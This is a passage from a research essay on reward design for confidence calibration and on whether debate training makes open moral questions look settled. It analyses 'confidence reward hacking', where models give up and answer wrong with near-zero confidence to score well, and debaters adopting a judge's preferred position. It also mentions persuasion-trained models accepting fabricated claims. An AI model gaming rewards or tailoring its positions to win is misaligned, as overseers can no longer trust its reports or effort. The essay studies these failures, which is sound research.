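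As a remedy, Lee and Lee ask the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. They penalize the squared difference between the two numbers when the answer is right, and the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This raised the Llama model's accuracy to 56.7%, recovering more than half of what it had lost, and lowered ECE to 0.25.

The remedy gives up the exact incentive to report *p*. If both penalties have weight λ, the most profitable confidence in the answer is

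$$\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

For example, with λ = 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward by stating about 63% confidence. A small push toward underconfidence may be useful when models tend to end up too confident, but it could make an already calibrated model underconfident.

### When giving up pays

A badly balanced reward can teach a model to give a wrong answer, or write "Unknown", and state a confidence near zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The model's stated confidence is accurate, but it has stopped trying to answer correctly. A wrong answer with high confidence would still earn the lowest reward.

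Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus *k* times the Brier score. A model that reports its true chance *p* of being correct gets *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence gets 0.

| Chance of being right | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
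| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

With the reward Damani and colleagues used (*k* = 1), an honest attempt always scores higher on average than giving up. At *k* = 2, it does so only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the reward contains no points for correctness, giving up always scores at least as well on average as trying.

Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows its accuracy after training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the sources removed:

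| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely changed it on another mathematics set.

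The ECE alone would not reveal such a failure, because a model that answers everything wrongly with zero confidence has an ECE of zero.

To rule out this incentive, Tan and colleagues set three main conditions on a reward. Higher confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Reporting the true chance of being right should give the highest average reward. That highest average should also rise with the chance of being right, so that the model is rewarded for becoming more accurate.

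Many rewards meet these conditions, and they differ in how severely they penalize small errors. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The Brier score deducts 0.04 whether the model states 70% or 30%. Another tested reward deducts about 0.022 for stating 70% and 0.032 for stating 30%. Both rewards are highest when the model states 50%, but the second penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence. In experiments on three small models, rewards like the second generally left models more overconfident than the Brier score did. The correctness-only reward, which never penalizes a misstated confidence, produced the most overconfidence. All these experiments again checked the models' answers against known answers.

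### A listener who should reject wrong answers

A reward can also depend on a listener without encouraging overconfidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) fine-tuned a speaker model on preference pairs built from a game in which the speaker answers trivia questions and a simulated listener decides whether to accept each answer. The pairs reflect both the listener's decision and whether the answer is right, so the speaker learns to get right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected.

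A simplified version of this reward shows how it differs from the win signals discussed earlier. Let *c* be the chance that the listener accepts an answer, which more confident wording might raise. The speaker gains 1 point for an accepted right answer, loses 1 for an accepted wrong answer, and gets 0 for a rejected answer. Its average reward is

$$pc - (1-p)c = (2p-1)c$$

Under these rewards, a speaker gains from sounding sure when it is probably right and doubtful when it is probably wrong. The prosecutor in the courtroom experiments, by contrast, gained from any rise in the juror's belief, and even the penalties for dishonest tactics did not reward it for expressing well-founded doubt.

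Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA. All three models became better calibrated with respect to a simulated listener. Their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, and they more often declined to answer. They also became considerably more truthful on TruthfulQA, which they had not been trained on.

This is the closest case of a persuasion-like reward that improves calibration. It also addresses tone, because the listener responds to the wording of the whole answer, whereas the scoring-rule methods reward only a number. But the simplified reward is also linear in *c*, so it teaches the speaker to sound sure above a 50% chance of being right and doubtful below it, and gives it no reason to make 60% sound different from 90%. A human listener might also interpret the same wording differently from the simulated one.

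The trivia answers are the answer key, and without them the reward would be an ordinary win signal.

### An opponent who states probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, adds a scoring rule to debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the protocol and reports an attempt to train language models on it.

The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. For example, it might split the claim that a character in a story left home because of a letter into the claims that the letter arrived before she left and that she read it. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability, say 90% and 60%. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong and splits that one further. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a trusted checker, called the oracle, to judge.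 The oracle's verdicts are treated as correct.

The estimator must assign a probability to every part of the argument, so the prover can gain by finding one that is too high or too low. The rules should also prevent the prover from hiding a false step among claims that nobody can easily refute. But the guarantees assume that the estimator is well calibrated, that small errors in the parts don't change the verdict on the whole, and that the players respond to each other nearly as well as they can.

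Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. They began with Llama-3.2-1B as both the prover and the estimator, with separate weights, and later tried models of about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Two larger commercial models served as the oracle, which made several checks and took a majority vote. The researchers trained the estimator to minimize its Brier score against the oracle's verdicts. They used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

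Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed from its starting point. The smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though its prompt included the passage.

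Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not produce behavior that reinforcement learning can find. Their results support this as a warning, but are weak evidence of how the protocol would work with capable players. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100. The debates were shallow, and the oracle's verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou also write that the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but the measurements mostly show a failure to learn. They say the results don't refute the protocol.

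Training could calibrate the estimator's probabilities without making the prover's arguments any less emphatic. The scoring rule applies to those probabilities, while the prover's reward depends on the estimator's mistakes and the outcome of the debate.

### Repair after training

Developers can also try to correct an overconfident model after reinforcement learning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model's hidden states contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

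Researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-14B to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and another model graded them against the known answers. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates the chance that an answer is right from Qwen's hidden state just before the answer. On EntityQuestions, a factual dataset not used to fit the probe, the probe's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for Qwen's stated confidence.

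The researchers then trained the model to state the probe's estimates. They sampled more answers with their reasoning, replaced every confidence number with the probe's estimate, and discarded examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The researchers changed this to the probe's estimate of 66 and left the rest of the text the same. They fine-tuned the base version of the model on the corrected examples. They call the method self-distillation because the model learns from its own answers and internal signals.

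Averaged over three factual datasets outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. It fell almost as far, to 0.135, when the researchers fine-tuned the finished reasoning model instead of the base version. The same training without the corrected numbers left it at 0.522. The lowest of these results, 0.099, came from giving all the sampled answers to a question the same estimate, the probe's average.

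Rescaling the original confidence worked much less well. A rescaling fitted on TriviaQA reduced ECE to 0.013 on that dataset, but left it at 0.274 on the other datasets. It also left AUROC almost unchanged on those datasets, whereas self-distillation raised it from 0.715 to 0.783.

Correcting only the final confidence score can make it differ from a confidence stated earlier in the reasoning. ConfTuner, another method in the comparison, trains the final score with a version of the Brier score. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. With self-distillation, the share was 0.1%, because the researchers had changed both numbers together.

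The probe mainly recognizes which questions the model can answer. It was little help in picking the right answer from several answers to the same question. It also fails on confident misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that option an average 67% chance of being correct. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

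Xi and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the overconfidence in finished reasoning models occurs because the models fail to report information they still have. The study did not test models trained on persuasion or debate, and the repair may work less well on them. The prosecutors in the courtroom experiments became more likely to accept fabricated claims as true, and if training erases the distinction between true and fabricated claims from a model's hidden states, a probe can't recover it.

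## Would debate training make open moral questions look settled?

The rewards that improved calibration all used some information about which answers were right. No such information exists for open moral questions, so a developer training a model on them would have to rely on a judge. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate. Nobody has yet tested whether debate training would teach a model to present such questions as settled. The indirect evidence makes this a reasonable worry if the judge has to choose a winning side, but a much weaker one if the judge rewards an accurate account of the disagreement.

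Philosophers often discuss the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, and 1,740 of them answered this one. PhilPapers gives these results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
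|---|---|
| Accept or lean toward not pushing | 56.0% |
| Accept or lean toward pushing | 22.0% |
| Undecided | 8.6% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 4.9% |
| The question is too unclear | 4.4% |
| Other answers | 4.8% |

A few respondents gave more than one answer, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Among philosophers who took a side, most opposed pushing, but more than a quarter favored it.

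### What calibration could mean without an answer key

We compare a model's confidence on factual questions with how often it is right, but we need a different standard for the footbridge case, and there are at least four candidates.

One possible standard for calibration is the spread of human opinion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) takes this approach, comparing a model's output distribution with the answers of human annotators. If 56% of people opposed pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others, a calibrated model would oppose it in about 56% of its answers. This is easy to measure, but a popular moral view can be wrong, and a model calibrated to a society that accepted slavery would defend it.

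A model could also match the spread while sounding certain in every answer, for example by opposing pushing in 56 conversations and endorsing it in 22 others. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) similarly argues that, on trivia questions, even a well-calibrated model misleads readers if it writes every answer without a hedge.

A developer could instead match the opinions of people who have studied the question. The philosophers' survey is an obvious source, though its "accept or lean toward" category combines people who are certain with people who barely have a view. The main objection is that expert judgments are also unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees to rate actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

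One of the actions was to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the PhilPapers survey, 66% of philosophers favored diverting it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants gave this action an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first, but 4.2 when they had just rated a case of pushing or dropping someone. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on the problem or a stable opinion about it, shifted as much as the other participants. The rating for pushing moved less, from 5.5 to 5.2, so the objection is weaker for the footbridge case.

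A more philosophical standard asks the model to hold credences, or degrees of belief, in moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should treat uncertainty between moral theories much as we treat uncertainty about facts. When the theories are comparable, we should choose the action with the highest expected value across them. For example, a model might give 30% credence to a theory on which only the number of lives matters, and 70% to one on which it is wrong to use a person as a means. Pushing saves four lives on balance, so the first theory values it at +4. If the second values it at −*w* on the same scale, the expected value is

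$$0.3 \times 4 - 0.7\,w = 1.2 - 0.7\,w$$

This is negative if *w* is greater than about 1.7. A model could therefore advise firmly against pushing while giving 30% credence to a theory that requires it. But nobody can check these credences. A model with 70% credence in the first theory and 30% in the second would be just as coherent, and would recommend pushing for any *w* below about 9.3. The value of *w* is also hard to justify, because it compares wrongs across theories that may have no common unit.

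The remaining standard is whether the model accurately reports that people still disagree. A good answer to the footbridge question would give the main positions, the reasons for them, and roughly how informed people divide among them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures for this kind of answer. Coverage is the share of the positions on a reference list that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's positions that are on the list.

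Suppose a list has four positions: one must push the man, one may push him but need not, one must not push him, and there is no fact of the matter. If an answer gives the two "must" positions and adds that the man deserves to die, its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. The objection, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes, is that the measure depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. A live dispute can also have a right answer, so a model could describe the disagreement perfectly without helping someone who has to decide.

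This last standard is still the most useful for testing debate training, because we can check much of what it requires. It also separates a model's verdict from its claims about the dispute. For example, a model that writes "Don't push, though about a fifth of philosophers would" takes a side without presenting the question as settled. If it writes "Nobody serious would push", it makes a false statement about philosophers, whichever verdict is right.

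The three faults that people call overconfidence have counterparts on open moral questions. A model may write in a tone that leaves no room for disagreement, underestimate how many informed people disagree, or stop recognizing what the opposing view recommends.

### Opinions before and after preference training

According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF narrowed models' opinions, concentrating their answers to survey questions on a few options. More recent work has compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models.

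*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three such pairs on 59 economic questions from a survey of Americans. In one task, each model answered many times as an individual participant, and the researchers compared the spread of its answers with that of the survey. In the other, the model directly estimated what share of people chose each option. The table gives the average error in each task, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's.

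| Model | As participants, base | As participants, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

An even split between the four options would have an error of 0.271. When they answered as participants, two of the three base models had slightly lower errors than that, and the third, Olmo-3-32B, had a slightly higher one. All three clearly beat an even split on another measure that gives credit for near misses. The post-trained models did much worse than an even split as participants, but two of the three estimated the split better than their base versions did. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best, with an error of 0.142.

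Post-training therefore seems to narrow the opinions in a model's answers without removing its information about how opinions vary. If the same is true of moral questions, a model whose answer is always "don't push" may still be able to report, when asked, that many philosophers disagree. But someone who has read a flat answer has little reason to ask whether philosophers disagree.

The narrowing matters most where people disagree. *SimBench* (2025) compared how well 13 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted human answers. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered them where opinion was most divided. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that when people split about evenly over how to act, the gap between many models' answers and people's was close to 50 points, the largest possible.

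Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 5 points off when people divide 95 to 5, but 50 points off when they divide evenly. Its error can therefore be larger on divided questions even if it is no worse at recognizing disagreement on them.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on moral questions. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments by readers. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the readers' share by about 34 percentage points on average. If readers are evenly split, a gap of that size means the model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time.

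The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Russo and colleagues tested only finished models, so these results can't show how much of the narrowing came from preference training.

The evidence is mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model after each stage of its training. Post-training moved the model's raw answers closer to human opinion on one collection of surveys and further from it on two others. The effect probably depends on which people's opinions the training data resemble.

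### How sure models are about moral dilemmas

A model can state high confidence in a moral answer and, in the same reply, deny that there is a right answer. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists the confidence ratings in 31 of the model's responses to trolley problems. Several of them rate confidence at 8 while also stating that there is no one "right" answer. The rating might refer to the argument the model had just given, or the model might give that number out of habit. Researchers who ask for confidence in a moral answer should therefore specify whether they mean confidence in the verdict, in the argument, or in the claim that most informed people agree.

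Models also tend to give a verdict when the prompt demands one. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models chose to divert the trolley and one declined to choose. In the Heinz dilemma, a standard case in moral psychology, all eight approved of a man stealing a drug when pressed to decide. Such answers can't show how settled a model treats a question as being, because the prompt didn't allow the model to leave it open.

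Models can be swayed from a moral answer even when they are highly confident in it. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) nudged models toward worse answers, for example by citing an authority or a majority. When the models' initial confidence was above 90%, they gave way on 41.2% of moral questions and 19.3% of factual ones. The comparison across only six models was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), but it suggests that the same confidence level may be a weaker sign of a stable answer on a moral question.

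Repeated sampling may be more informative. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for a verdict on the same dilemmas several times, then changed details of how each was presented. Each model was more likely to reverse its verdict after the change on dilemmas where its verdicts had already varied, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Variation between samples is therefore a weak sign that a model's verdict is fragile, even if each verdict sounds certain.

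### Debates on subjective questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any other existing study to testing debate on open moral questions. It tested finished models and did not train any, so its results show what a judge would reward but not what a model would learn.

The researchers asked four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and repeated each question five times. They treated a model's most common answer to a question as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

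Each model then read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's belief, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would face a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. They apparently chose the position they expected to win with instead of the one they had given before.

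The debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and was instructed to be objective, but it still tended to favor the same position on a question regardless of who argued for it. Its verdicts agreed 84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% with a single advocate. If these figures give the share of verdicts on the more common side, a judge choosing at random would score only about 58% to 64%.

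Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. The choice of questions may also explain some of the agreement. The collection included dilemmas with fairly clear answers, and dropping the questions on which models wavered probably removed many of the most open ones.

The models won more often when they defended their prior beliefs. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. These results could both hold if the debate judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs and so accepted weaker arguments for them. In that case, neither the quality of an argument nor its success reliably predicts what the model would answer outside the debate.

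### Four steps from winning to settled answers

The argument that debate training would make open questions look settled has four steps: the judge must pick a winner, sounding certain helps a debater win, there is no answer key to expose overclaiming, and the habit carries over into ordinary answers. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

A judge usually has to pick a winner. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues could express doubt by splitting its eight votes evenly, but neither player earns more by showing that the question is open. A developer could avoid making the debate about a verdict by asking the judge "Which player described the disagreement more accurately?" instead of "Should one push the man?"

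It is less clear that sounding certain helps a player win a moral debate. It does in the emphasis game by assumption, and some model judges penalize hedges even on correct answers. But people and reward models have shown little preference for emphatic wording over plain statements. Carro and colleagues did not measure tone, but their results suggest that the judge's preferred position may matter more than tone does.

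Training on such a preference could lead a model to give almost the same answer every time, without any change in tone. Suppose a judge sides with "don't push" 84.5% of the time, whoever argues for it. Choosing that side then earns a reward 0.69 higher than choosing the other. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the formula given earlier turns an even choice between the sides into a 99.9% preference for "don't push". This calculation is only illustrative, because the opponent would also be learning.

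The lack of an answer key removes only some of the checks on overclaiming. Nobody can prove that "don't push" is right or wrong, and methods that calibrate a model without labels don't solve this. But *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a well-calibrated model can help correct another. If the first always gives 50% for a set of events and the second averages 40% for them, the second can't also be calibrated. With base models as the reference, the method reduced calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

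Their method doesn't use the outcomes, but it still assumes that outcomes exist and that the reference model is calibrated to them. We have no grounds for calling any model calibrated in that sense on the footbridge question, and the correction would only make one model's views more like another's.

Even if an opponent can't show that a verdict is wrong, they can expose false claims about who disagrees and inconsistencies in the reasons given. If Alice writes that no serious philosopher would push, Bob can cite the survey. He can also point out that a rule against ever killing one person to save five conflicts with her approval of diverting the trolley.

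Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide the most direct evidence that one-sided training carries over to ordinary answers in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used questions about everyday decisions where opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose the answer that fitted one side, then tested them on new, neutrally worded questions.

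After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the training questions, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new ones. The preference extended to work and family, two topics left out of training. It also appeared when models answered in their own words, although training used only multiple-choice questions. RLHF and DPO produced the same kind of shift.

With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the assigned view. This resembles the decline in the courtroom experiments, where prosecutors trained on persuasion accepted more of their fabricated claims as true. Failing to switch sides is more serious than a one-sided default, because a user who asks for the other side may not get it.

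Dierking and colleagues rewarded positions directly and deliberately made the training one-sided, so their results show that a position can spread, but not that an advocate's tone can. Whether debate training would be similarly one-sided depends on how players get their sides. If the rules assign sides at random, the model argues for pushing in half its debates and against it in the rest, so it keeps practicing both cases but may learn to sound certain in each. If players choose their sides, they may settle on the one the judge prefers, and the model could become worse at arguing the other.

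### What might keep the question open

A person who reads a whole debate about the footbridge case will see that the question is contested, because an opponent argues the other side. This is an advantage over a single advocate. But a deployed model might give users only its first answer, and debate training could make that answer more one-sided, because a debater whose opponent will present the other side has no need to present it and weakens its own case by doing so.

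A model trained to debate might also argue one-sidedly only when asked to, as a lawyer argues for a client in court but gives balanced advice in the office. Dierking and colleagues offer some support for treating a model's default answers separately from its other abilities. When they fine-tuned a one-sided model only to recognize which answer fitted which view, it regained much of its ability to argue the other side, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. But the original one-sided training had changed the model's answers even to prompts with no instruction to take a side. This is a reason not to assume that a debater's habits will disappear when nobody asks for a debate.

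Some moral questions deserve confidence. It is wrong to torture a child for amusement, and a model that described this as a matter of perspective would misinform the user. Constant hedging is therefore also an error, and a developer could easily cause it by penalizing every firm moral statement. The *SimBench* result suggests that the decisiveness models gain from post-training helps where people agree. But agreement is an imperfect guide, since some views that most people once accepted, such as the defense of slavery, were badly wrong. A model should be able to say that a widely held view is mistaken, as long as it doesn't hide that people hold it.

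A judge who can penalize overclaiming offers the strongest protection, because the penalty changes what the debaters learn. How well this works depends on the scoring.

### Three answers to the footbridge question

Consider three possible answers:

- *Certain.* Pushing is wrong because it uses the man as a tool, and no serious thinker disputes this.
- *Balanced.* Pushing is probably wrong because it uses the man as a tool. But about a fifth of philosophers would push, mainly because it saves five lives at the cost of one, and many others don't take a side.
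- *Undecided.* This is a difficult question, and it depends on your values.

A win-or-lose judge compares each answer with an opponent's case for pushing and picks a winner. Another judge scores each answer's account of the dispute out of ten, with up to four points for presenting the main positions fairly, up to three for describing how opinion divides, and up to three for explaining the answer's own conclusion. An answer loses three points for a false claim about the state of opinion. The numbers below are illustrative.

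| Answer | Chance of winning | Positions | State of opinion | Reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.60 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Undecided | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The win-or-lose judge rates the certain answer only modestly higher than the others, but training can make the model give it far more often. If the model starts out giving each answer a third of the time, training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 makes it give the certain answer 72% of the time, the balanced one 27%, and the undecided one 1%. If the reward is instead the other judge's total divided by ten, the model gives the balanced answer more than 99.9% of the time.

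A win-or-lose judge could still learn from a good opponent. Suppose the certain answer's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.35 when the opponent cites the survey and the judge accepts the point. As in the exposure model, both steps are necessary, and the balanced answer does better if they happen together in more than 40% of debates. An opponent arguing for pushing has a clear reason to mention that many philosophers agree, so this protection may work better for open moral questions than for difficult mathematics. It would work less well if the judge already thought that pushing was obviously wrong.

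The scored judge doesn't reward hedging in general. If the question is whether torturing a child for amusement is wrong, a firm answer can earn all ten points by truthfully stating that informed opinion is not divided. An answer that invents two respectable sides would lose points for misdescribing that opinion. The undecided answer does badly on both questions because it gives the reader almost no information.

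This judge needs a kind of answer key that shows how opinion divides, but good surveys exist for relatively few moral questions. For the rest, the judge would have to estimate, and even the best estimates in the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues misplaced about 14% of the answers. A model could also learn to add "philosophers disagree" to every answer, unless the training included enough questions on which philosophers agree.

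Dierking and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximizes the usual reward while keeping the model's answers close to those proportions. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one cultural value while bringing the spread of answers on another closer to its target.

But their mathematical analysis shows that the ideal solution changes only how often each perspective appears. Within each perspective, it keeps the same mix of answers as ordinary RLHF. If 90% of the answers against pushing were emphatic before the correction, 90% of them would still be emphatic afterward. So the method could restore the range of opinions across conversations, but each user could still get an answer that sounds settled.

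### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would train copies of one model in five ways, with the same number of training steps:

| Training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides, win-or-lose judge | Whether arguing both sides teaches certainty about each |
| Debate with chosen sides, win-or-lose judge | Whether the model adopts the judge's preferred positions |
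| Single advocate | Whether an opponent helps |
| Debate with a judge who scores the account of the dispute | Whether a different reward prevents the damage |
| Mathematics with an answer key | How much change comes from reinforcement learning in general |

The first four copies would train on the same moral and political questions. Before and after training, the researchers would ask each copy, in an ordinary user's words, about moral questions left out of that training, including the footbridge case. They would also ask these questions with a debate prompt, to see whether any change appeared only when the copy was debating.

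Researchers could test for each fault separately. Readers who didn't know how a model had been trained would judge whether its answer presented the question as settled. The model would also estimate what share of informed people disagree, and the researchers could compare that estimate with survey results. Finally, the model would match answers to the moral views they express and make the best case for the side it rejected, and the researchers would score that case for coverage and validity.

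The dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected would suit part of this test, because the Reddit readers who judged them ranged from almost complete agreement to an even split. The philosophers' survey would be a useful second source, since those readers are not experts. Given what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, the researchers should also ask each question in a separate conversation, so that an earlier dilemma can't influence the answer.

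If the share of open questions that a model presents as settled rose from 20% to 30%, the researchers would need about 290 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs for each version, since a single run might go wrong for unrelated reasons.

If the two versions trained on win-or-lose debate presented more open moral questions as settled in ordinary conversations, and the version trained on mathematics did not, that would confirm the worry. If the increase appeared only with the debate prompt, the effect would not have carried over into ordinary conversations. If the models sounded more certain but still accurately estimated how much people disagree, developers could probably correct the problem by asking for a balanced answer. That would not work if the models had also become worse at recognizing opposing views.

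The researchers would also have to report results for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A version that left every question open would look like a success on the footbridge case, even though it hadn't learned which moral questions are open.
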